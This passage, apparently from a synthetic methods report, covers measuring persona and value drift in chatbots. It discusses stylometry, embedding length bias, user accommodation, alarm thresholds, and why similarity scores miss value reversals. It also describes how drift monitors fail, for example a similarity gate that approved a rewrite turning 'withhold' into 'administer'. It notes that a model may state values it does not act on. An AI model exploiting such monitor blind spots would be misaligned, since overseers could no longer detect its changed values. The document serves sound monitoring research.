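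The choice of the other persona greatly affects the score. The same late answers score 0.40 if the comparison is a taciturn fisherman at a distance of 0.20, but 0.08 if it is a pop star at 0.60. The no-persona answers are a good standard choice because every study of a prompted persona can collect them. For a trained persona, the researcher has to pick a prompted character and report which one.

Errors in the noise floor also affect the score, which would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 if the true floor were 0.12. The bootstrap should therefore recalculate all three distances in each resample. Some scores will be negative by chance, and a researcher who changes them to 0 will raise the average and find drift where there is none.

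### How much text a style profile needs

A short answer contains too few words for a reliable count. If a writer uses "the" for 6% of words, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / n)

where n is the number of words. This treats each word as an independent draw, which is only roughly true. For the keeper's early answer of 17 words, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. At 900 words it is 0.8 points, and at 2,500 words 0.5.

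The minimum text length reported in authorship research varies widely with the task. Haining Wang cites a study by Eder (2015) that put the minimum for identifying a text's author at about 2,500 words for Latin prose and 5,000 for novels in English and three other languages. With samples of 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong.

Deciding whether two texts share an author takes less text. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German posts from Reddit and Twitter. The F1 score of the existing methods it compared rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900. But very short texts can make a method useless. In another study that Wang cites, cutting texts to 250 characters lowered one program's score from 0.923 to 0.505.

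A drift study is closer to the second task, so blocks of about 900 words are a sensible starting point for style profiles. At 17 words per answer, the keeper would need 53 answers to fill one block. More text would be safer, because these studies compared different human writers, and two personas played by one model may differ less. Wang notes that pooling several short texts can make up for their length. The early and late blocks should be equally long and cover the same probes. Detecting a single conspicuous habit, such as exclamation marks in a persona that never used them, takes far less text.

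Length can also affect comparisons between conditions. In Konnelly and colleagues' study of simulated customers, average transcript length correlated at 0.79 with the AUC across the five customer-service agents. Longer conversations give a persona more chances to show its style. With only five data points, the correlation is not statistically significant (p is about 0.11), but it is consistent with the authorship results.

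To check whether length explained the advantage of their feature-level prompts, Konnelly and colleagues cut every sample to the same number of characters, in one case only 150. The overall advantage remained, so differences in length did not cause it. Cutting texts this way keeps only their openings, so a drift study should instead take equal amounts of text from the early and late parts.

### Length also moves embeddings

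Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut them to different lengths and calculated the average cosine similarity between comments. With DeBERTa, a general language model, the average rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was built for comparing texts, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Two of the three models therefore rated longer comments as more similar, even though the authors and topics were the same at every length.

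If the keeper's answers got shorter during a conversation, such a model might place them further from the references for that reason alone. BGE's change of 0.16 is four times the excess of 0.04 in the earlier example. Length could have a smaller effect when comparing two answers to the same probe, since both are about the same thing.

The direction of the error from text length is hard to predict. On answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words under all-mpnet-base-v2, and hardly changed under BGE. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the error comes from averaging over content that changes within a long text, so length alone may be a poor guide. If so, adding new subjects to an answer would shift its embedding more than making the same point at greater length.

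The mistake can produce a convincing false result. A study by Liu found that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments in another changed much less. Liu and Shu later showed that the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from the whole collection, which removed everything about the original except its length. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups.

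A drift study can use the same placebo test. The researcher collects many answers to the probe in fresh chats, some short and some long, and replaces each late answer with a fresh one of similar length. If the replacements are as far from the references as the late answers were, length is enough to explain the distance. The researcher can also compare late answers only with references in the same length band, which is how Liu and Shu corrected their own scores.

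Researchers warn against a common remedy, subtracting the average vector from every embedding and rescaling the results to length 1. In data from a story-writing experiment, stories by people who had seen an AI's idea were more alike than stories by people who had not. After this adjustment, all three embedding models showed them as less alike.

Matching for length can hide drift when brevity is part of the persona. If the keeper's answers grow from 17 words to 60, a comparison within length bands would partly hide that drift. The average length should therefore appear as a separate result.

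### When the model imitates the user

People tend to pick up each other's way of talking, which linguists call accommodation or convergence. Language models do something similar. If a cheerful user writes to the keeper with lots of exclamation marks and the keeper starts using them too, the distance from the references rises. The persona's expression has really changed, but the user's style caused the change, and it might not happen with a gruff user.

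Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave 16 open models the beginnings of conversations between people, taken from everyday English dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. From the sixth turn on, the model replaced one of the speakers. The researchers compared each reply with the turn before it, and did the same with what the person had really said and with a random line from the same collection. For length, they used

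similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A reply of 30 words to a message of 10 scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

The models' replies matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than human replies did in 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and collection. They reused more of its words than people did in 79.2% of combinations, and more of its proper nouns in 35.4%. Instruction-tuned models generally imitated the previous turn less than models without that training, though they repeated more proper nouns. Commercial chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the overall percentages may overstate how much they imitate users. The length result is also uncertain because the researchers capped replies at 40 tokens, which prevented the long answers that chatbots often give.

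The replies also resembled the earlier turns of the speaker the model had taken over from. The tendency to continue in the style of the context can therefore help maintain a persona. For example, a model that has already given many gruff replies as the keeper has many gruff replies to imitate.

In May 2026, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations per language and two to ten exchanges in each. The measure is

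convergence = P(reply has the feature, if the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 30% of all replies contain a negation, but the share rises to 51% among replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.21. Unlike the formula for length, this one can measure each side of the conversation separately. The table gives the English results.

| Feature | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT |
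|---|---|---|
| Function words, average of nine classes | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Negations only | 0.213 | 0.081 |
| Frequent nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 |

In two collections of conversations between people, the averages for function words were between 0.020 and 0.036, so ChatGPT converged about twice as much as the people did. The function-word score is better evidence of imitated style than the noun score, because a useful answer to a question about a file has to mention the file.

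The most useful result for measuring drift is that imitation showed no consistent change over time. Blevins fitted a trend over the turns for each combination of language, feature type and side of the conversation. Only 10 of the 32 trends were significant, and those went in both directions. If this holds for other models, imitation should appear early and stay about the same, which makes it a weak explanation for a score that climbs steadily over a conversation with the same user, but a better one for a sudden jump after the user's style has changed. However, the conversations were short and came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result may not apply to current models or to sessions of several hundred turns.

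To test whether the model is imitating the user, a researcher can measure the distance from the model's replies to the user's recent messages as well as to the references. A decrease in the distance to the user's messages isn't enough to show imitation, because the user and the model may just have moved to the same subject. The researcher also needs to compare the replies with other users' messages about that subject.

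| Distance from the keeper's replies to | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| This user's messages | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Other users' messages on the same subject | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The replies have moved 0.15 closer to this user but only 0.02 closer to other users, so 0.13 of the change is specific to this user. Liu and Shu use a similar control for people on Reddit, comparing each reply with the comment it answers and with a comment of similar length by a third person in the same thread. A style measure suits this test better than a sentence embedding because the test is meant to show whether the keeper has picked up the user's manner.

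A researcher who controls the user's side can test for imitation more directly by running the same conversation twice, once with terse messages and once with chatty ones that ask for the same things. If the keeper drifts only with the chatty user, imitation is the likely cause. A fixed probe in neutral wording then shows whether the keeper returns to its usual manner once the chatty messages stop.

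### Where to set the alarm

Developers who monitor a persona continuously need a threshold at which the score triggers a warning. *Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) published a set of thresholds as part of the Agent Stability Index, a score for systems in which several AI agents work together. The index combines 12 measures in four groups of three. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable.

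| Group | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Embedding similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs |
| Use of tools | 0.25 | How often the agent picks each tool |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often the agents agree |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | Variation in the length of outputs |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and the index covers windows of 50 interactions. Rath reports that "detectable drift", defined as an index below 0.85, began after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114.

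These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled how agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 might behave, but did not observe drift in deployed agents. The median onset of 73 interactions therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions and the chosen threshold, and is not a reason to expect a real chatbot to drift at its seventy-third reply. In the simulation, comparison systems started at 0.94 and the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first. At that rate, a system falls below 0.85 after about 56 interactions and below 0.75 after about 119.

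The paper also uses two thresholds besides 0.85. It defines drift as an index below 0.75 in three consecutive windows, and it classifies types of drift among cases that stayed below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. It bases none of the three on the harm a false alarm would do or on people's judgments.

The weights are a bigger problem for measuring a persona. Embedding similarity is one of three measures in a group with a weight of 0.30, so it contributes at most 0.10 to the index. If it fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be 0.90, and none of the three thresholds would trigger a warning. An agent could therefore lose its persona completely and still count as stable if it kept using its tools in the same way.

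Waiting for three windows in a row adds less protection than it seems. If the windows move forward one interaction at a time, the first and third share 48 of their 50 interactions, so they will nearly always agree. Windows that don't overlap give more independent confirmation but delay the warning.

A threshold based on the noise floor is easier to defend. The researcher scores reference answers set aside earlier and chooses the distance that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. More checks still make a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 12 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a stable conversation is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

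The threshold can be set using conversations that people have labelled as drifted or intact. Kiefer and colleagues choose theirs on separate validation data with Youden's J, the share of true cases detected minus the share of other cases wrongly flagged. Suppose a scaled drift threshold of 0.20 flags 80% of drifted conversations and 10% of intact ones, while a threshold of 0.10 flags 95% and 40%. J is 0.70 for the first threshold and 0.55 for the second, so the first is better.

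J does not account for how rare drift is. If 20 of 1,000 conversations drift, the better threshold catches 16 of them but also flags 98 of the 980 intact ones, so only about one warning in seven is correct. That may be acceptable if a warning just sends the transcript to a human reader. If a warning automatically resets the conversation, there are too many false alarms, and the developer should choose a higher threshold even though it will miss more drift.

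## Changes of values that the scores miss

A persona can change what it endorses while its wording stays almost the same. Suppose a user asks the lighthouse keeper whether to tell a sister a comforting lie, and the keeper's reference answer is "I would rather not lie to her." The table gives the unigram F1, the single-word overlap score, for two possible later answers.

| Later answer | Shared words | F1 | Value |
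|---|---|---|---|
| I would rather lie to her | 6 | 0.92 | Reversed |
| Deceiving her is something I'd refuse to do | 2 | 0.27 | Kept |

All six words of the first answer occur in the seven-word reference, so precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and F1 is 0.92. The second answer has eight words and shares only "her" and "to" with the reference, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.27. A developer who treats any F1 below 0.5 as drift would flag the honest answer but not the dishonest one.

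Style measures are no better at detecting the reversal, because it removes only one function word and leaves the tone unchanged. Removing one "not" from a 900-word block lowers the rate of that word by 0.11 per 100 words. If the rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.2, Burrows's Delta over 100 common words changes by only about 0.006.

### Why embeddings miss a reversal

Sentence embeddings compare content, but they may still miss a change of values. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) point out in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that developers mainly train and test embedding models on tasks that reward placing texts close together when they discuss the same topic or answer a similar query. This suits a search engine, because someone who searches for advice on lying to a sister may want to read arguments on both sides.

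Averaging can also dilute the decisive word in a long sentence, just as it dilutes a few gruff words in a long answer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence embedding model. A 44-word sentence from US federal regulations says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gives 0.98. Part of the reason may be that "very well" adds two words and "not" only one. The change to "may not" is also a mild reversal, since funding that may be available may also not be. This single example can't show how common the problem is.

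Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how eight general-purpose embedding models handle negation, using a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each model placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence of the pair.

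| Human rating of the pair, from 0 to 1 | Negation closer than the second sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different topics, or little in common) | 99.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 51.6% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly the same meaning) | 22.8% |

On average, the models scored a negated sentence about as similar to the original as a sentence that people consider roughly equivalent to it. In one example, the original was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and people had rated the similarity of the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both a similarity of 0.95.

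In the study by Qiu and colleagues, comparing texts sentence by sentence agreed best with human ratings of meaning. This method can still miss a change of values, because when a sentence is reversed, its closest match is often the original sentence.

### Tests with reversed opinions and instructions

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested similarity scores directly on a model persona whose values changed during a conversation. The closest evidence comes from studies of people's opinions and of instructions to AI agents.

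Blair and colleagues wanted to know whether embeddings could group participants in online debates by what they think. They had GPT-4o rewrite each statement twice, once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the words, and once keeping the opinion but using different words. This produced 875 sets of three texts, each containing an original and its two rewrites. One original said that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. Its similarity under sentence-T5-XL was 0.87 to the reversed version and 0.82 to the version that kept the opinion.

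Three of the models they tested also appear in Cao's study. The table shows how often each model placed the faithful version closer than the reversed one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Cao's negated sentences | Blair and colleagues' reversed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 79.8% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.5% | 8.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 76.7% | 26.7% |

The texts differ in several ways, but wording is probably the main reason for the gap. Paraphrases in Cao's test often share many words with the original, as in the polar bear example, whereas Blair and colleagues asked for different vocabulary in theirs. A fourth model, sentence-T5-XL, scored 48.3% on Blair and colleagues' test, so none of the four models did better than guessing.

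The same four models picked the statement a participant preferred 58% to 65% of the time when participants had written and voted on the statements themselves. Blair and colleagues attribute this modest success to people who agree often using the same words. A drift metric could likewise appear to detect value shifts in ordinary conversations because the wording changes too, then miss a shift in which the wording stays the same.

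Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a drift detector in a working agent system. The detector was supposed to check that a rewritten instruction kept its meaning, and to raise a warning if the cosine distance exceeded 0.4. It raised no warning for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because their distances were at most 0.168. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to begin with "Administer", and its distance was 0.039.

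A lower threshold would not have made the detector work, because faithful rewrites had distances of up to 0.131. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, the detector's balanced accuracy was at most 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of changed rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed.

The detector did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed, and better on reversals with "not". A persona's values can weaken in the same way, as when "I must not lie to her" becomes "I should not lie to her". Frias tested short instructions generated by a language model, mostly about software and clinical work, so the exact rates may not carry over to dialogue. Still, the 56 misses are a strong reason not to rely on a threshold that nobody has tested on reversals.

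### Information that cosine similarity underweights

As with gruffness, an embedding may contain the difference between refusing to lie and being willing to lie even when cosine similarity hardly reflects it. In this invented example, each vector's three numbers stand for subject, wording and stance.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the original | Cosine after doubling the third number |
|---|---|---|---|
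| Original | (6, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal in the same words | (6, 3, −2) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase with the same stance | (6, −3, 2) | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Plain cosine similarity rates the statement with the reversed stance as closer to the original than the paraphrase is, because the vectors have larger values for wording than for stance. Doubling the stance value in every vector makes the paraphrase the closer of the two, without adding any information.

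Negation leaves a clear trace in real embeddings. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, used 1,000 pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", and ranked the dimensions by how strongly they reflected the difference. Using only the top-ranked dimensions, a simple classifier identified the negated sentence about 93% of the time for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match texts with images, adding "not" also shifts the text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score captures this shift poorly.

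However, detecting the word "not" is easier than detecting a value. The word is absent from "I'd refuse to lie to her" but appears in "I would not hesitate to lie to her", which expresses a willingness to lie.

Cao tried to make the cosine more sensitive to negation by reweighting the dimensions. For each dimension, Cao calculated how much more it contributes to the similarity with a paraphrase than to the similarity with a negation, averaged over a set of examples. If this average is v for a dimension, then

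weight = e^(a × v) / sum of e^(a × v) over all dimensions

The constant a sets how strongly the weights favour dimensions that reflect negation. The table gives averages over eight models.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple negation (chance 50%) | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Negation combined with opposites, using weights from simple negation (chance 33%) | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| The same, using weights from 200 examples of this kind | 59.2% | 73.7% |

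Reweighting therefore helps a little in general and a good deal when the examples resemble the eventual use. It also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one percentage point. For the lighthouse keeper, a researcher would probably need examples in the keeper's own voice about the values in question. Even then the gain is uncertain, because when Opitz and Michail reweighted embeddings of numbers and units, the correlation with the true distances hardly improved.

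Blair and colleagues also retrained the models on synthetic sets of reversed and faithful rewrites. On the 875 difficult sets, this raised accuracy from 48% to 80% for sentence-T5-XL, but only from 8% to 27% for all-mpnet-base-v2. Without retraining sentence-T5-XL, they then used participants' votes to learn which directions in its vectors mattered for each topic. This reached 81%, which is good evidence that the original vectors already contained much of the information. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) likewise found that models without targeted training matched arguments by topic regardless of the requested stance, and that such training improved them substantially.

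The same gap appears in the internal activations of chat models. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had three small open models play 30 personas for 15 turns and recorded their activations before each reply. It then tried four ways of identifying the persona from those activations.

| Method | AUC for Llama | AUC for Qwen | AUC for Mistral |
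|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine in 10 dimensions chosen with persona labels | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine in the 10 dimensions with the most variation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The last row is a reason for caution about principal component analysis, which Luo and Laban used before measuring distances between personas. The directions in which texts vary most may not be the ones that distinguish personas. However, Sun and colleagues studied activations, not embeddings of finished responses, and their personas differed in profession, formality and emotion, not specifically in values.

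### Political personas with similar function words

Values can also affect which facts and people a model mentions. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 write encyclopedia articles under neutral, left-leaning and conservative personas. They compared the personas on a sample of 30 subjects per model and topic that had articles under all three.

In articles about the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning persona gave more space to Malcolm X, the organiser Bayard Rustin and the Black Panthers, while the conservative persona gave more to Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress. In articles about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona used words from a list that includes "exploitation" and "plunder" more often than the conservative persona, by 5.6 per 1,000 words.

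Saeed and Razniewski compared the counts of 100 function words and found that they hardly differed between personas, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 throughout. With Llama, most section headings were the same too. A researcher who relied on function words would have concluded that the persona made almost no difference.

Part of this stability comes from the measure, because the most common words dominate raw counts. Suppose "the", "of" and "not" make up 6%, 4% and 0.2% of one text, and 6%, 4% and 0.8% of another. The second text uses "not" four times as often, yet the cosine similarity is 0.997. Saeed and Razniewski don't report function-word similarity between different models, so we can't tell whether 0.96 is unusually high for encyclopedia articles. Burrows's Delta might have separated the personas better, since it adjusts for how much each word normally varies.

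The personas were different from the start, so this was not drift. But a researcher could easily use the same method to look for drift, by listing the people, institutions and causes that a persona tends to mention and counting them in early and late answers to the same question. The counts would show how much attention the persona gives to each one, but not whether it approves of them, since an article could mention Malcolm X often in order to criticise him.

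### When only the tone changes

The scores can also indicate drift when a persona's values haven't changed. Suppose the keeper's late answer about the sister is "Honesty is so important! I'd always tell her the truth, even when it's hard." The only word it shares with the reference is "her", so F1 is 0.10, and a style measure would probably pick up the exclamation mark and the chattier sentences. The persona has drifted, because the keeper is no longer gruff, but the keeper is as honest as before.

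Changes of tone like this do occur. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked models prompted to be cold or sarcastic. The cold personas became warmer over the conversation in all three models, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile. The study did not examine whether the personas' values also changed. A developer using a general distance score to detect value shifts could therefore get warnings about many such conversations without learning whether any values had changed.

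Changes of tone matter for many personas, so the remedy is to keep reporting them, but not as changes of values. The evidence also counts against Luo and Laban's assumption that paraphrasing hardly moves an embedding. In all 180 comparisons in Frias's data, a full rewording moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as a reversal that kept most of the words.

### Testing a metric with matched pairs

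Before using a score to look for value shifts, a researcher should test it on pairs of texts already known to express the same value or opposite values. The basic test compares pairs that express opposite values in nearly the same wording with pairs that express the same value in different wording. If the mean distance is smaller for the first kind, the score is more sensitive to wording than to values, and a low distance in the real study is no evidence that the persona's values have stayed the same.

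This test can make a metric look worse than it is. When Frias compared only these two kinds of pairs, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of an embedding set-up and a task, so every reversal scored as more similar than every paraphrase. Frias then added the two missing kinds, near-copies with the same meaning and reversals in new words. With the amount of shared wording held constant, the AUC for the same set-ups ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The difference in wording had hidden the fact that some embedding models could detect reversals fairly well.

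It is also easy to credit a score with detecting changes of meaning when it may be detecting only changes of wording. Kersting and colleagues tested whether a plain cosine search could tell faithful rewrites of regulations from rewrites that contradicted or distorted the originals, and it reached an AUC of 0.92. But they had asked for the faithful rewrites to change the wording only slightly, so a measure of wording alone might have done well.

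A complete test therefore needs all four kinds of pairs. The table compares each answer with "I would rather not lie to her."

| Later answer | Value | Wording | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not lie to her | Kept | Kept | 0.92 |
| I would rather lie to her | Flipped | Kept | 0.92 |
| Deceiving her is something I'd refuse to do | Kept | Changed | 0.27 |
| Deceiving her is something I'd agree to do | Flipped | Changed | 0.27 |

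In this example, F1 depends entirely on the wording. An embedding might do slightly better. Suppose the mean cosine distances, in the same order, are 0.03, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.23. Flipping the value adds 0.04 when the wording stays the same and 0.03 when it changes, while changing the wording adds 0.16 or 0.17. The score responds to values, but only about a fifth as much as to wording. Since a model normally rephrases its answers, a flipped value would be hard to notice.

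The test takes five steps.

1. **Write the pairs.** Start from about 50 of the persona's reference answers that express a value, and write all four versions of each. Include weaker commitments, changed quantities and changed priorities as well as negations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a similar range, from hedged statements to "There is no evidence that..." and outright negation.
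2. **Check them.** Have someone who has not seen the scores judge whether each version keeps the value. Then check that the kept and flipped versions share about the same number of words with the reference.
3. **Compare the two mean distances from the basic test.** This shows what is likely to happen when a model reverses a value in familiar words.
4. **Compare kept and flipped values separately for each kind of wording.** Calculate an AUC as well as the means, because a difference of 0.04 is useful only if the distances vary little.
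5. **Repeat the test on pairs by a different writer.** Frias combined cosine similarity with word overlap to correct for wording, and the correction scored 0.75 on the original examples but only 0.53, close to chance, on separately written ones.

An AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.26 with ten pairs of each kind, as in Frias's study, and about ±0.11 with 50 of each.

Passing the test doesn't make a single threshold reliable. In Frias's data, the best threshold moved by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, depending on how much wording the texts shared, and a monitoring program can't predict how much a model will rephrase its next answer.

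### What to add when values matter

**Contradiction detection.** Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A researcher can run an NLI model on pairs of sentences from the early and late answers to look for contradictions. This tests for reversals directly, since "I would rather lie to her" contradicts the reference no matter how many words they share.

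Checking for contradictions with an NLI model doesn't catch every change of values. "I would rather not lie to her" and "Her peace of mind comes first" do not contradict each other, but the second may mean that the keeper now puts comfort above honesty. The model can also report a contradiction where no value has changed, for example if the keeper first recommends a walk and later advises staying indoors.

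The NLI model that Frias tried may also be less accurate on new material. Its AUC was 0.83 on one set of rewrites but 0.53 on a separately written set. The second figure has a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been moderately useful on that set or worse than guessing. For now, it seems best to use contradiction warnings to select answers for a person to read.

**Coding choices and refusals.** A person or a judge model can record what each response recommends, refuses or puts first. For the question about the sister, the categories might be "tell the truth", "lie" and "avoid the question". *ArguAgent* (2026), which groups school pupils for discussion by their views, uses a language model to classify their claims. Its developers first tried embeddings, but these were less reliable and failed to separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape". They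 describe their validation as preliminary, with one person coding 200 answers.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies coding to simulated societies of language-model agents. It places each persona on a five-point scale between two opposing values and compares its position in the first two conversations with its position over the whole history. Under a strict standard, 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's drifted, compared with 0.8% and 2.4% under a lenient one. The choice of standard therefore changed the drift rate about as much as the choice of model. Late changes are harder to detect because the whole history includes the first two conversations. Comparing the first conversations with the last would avoid this.

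Embeddings trained to recognise stance are cheaper than coding, but they need checking too. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) used one to score messages about climate change by Llama 3.1 agents. The scores correlated moderately with human ratings of 100 messages. They were accurate for messages expressing strong agreement that people cause climate change, but less reliable for sceptical ones. The scores would therefore become less reliable as a persona drifted towards scepticism.

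Counting refusals requires clear rules, because a response may refuse one part of a request and help with another, or refuse because it lacks information. The requests must also stay the same, or the refusal rate can rise just because users start asking for riskier things. Small samples make it hard to tell a real change from chance. If the keeper refuses to help with a lie in nine of ten early answers and six of ten late ones, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30. With the same rates in samples of 50 (45 and 30 refusals), the p-value is about 0.001.

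A dilemma forces the persona to choose between two things it values, such as honesty and a sister's peace of mind. The researcher poses the same dilemma in each test and records the choice and the reason given. The dilemmas have to cover the values that matter, because some answers can stay steady while others shift. For example, the models that Ding and colleagues tested still answered identity questions normally but began to state preferences.

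Measuring values at several points in a conversation is better than measuring them at only two. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks how models balance pairs of competing values in conversations that all open with the same user message. In one condition, the researchers steered the model towards power and away from universalism, the value it favoured by default. All four steering methods moved it towards power for the first three or four turns. With one of them, the model then moved back and favoured universalism again by the seventh turn. Checking only the fourth turn would have led to the opposite conclusion from checking only the seventh.

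Dilemmas also have weaknesses. A small change in wording may change the model's choice, so each dilemma needs several versions. A model may also recognise a familiar test and give the expected answer. Most importantly, a model may not act on the choice it states. In the studies of simulated students with ADHD, the models' descriptions of themselves stayed nearly constant while their behaviour in conversation changed. If the keeper still says that lying to a sister is wrong, a later request for help writing her an untrue letter would test whether the keeper acts on that view.
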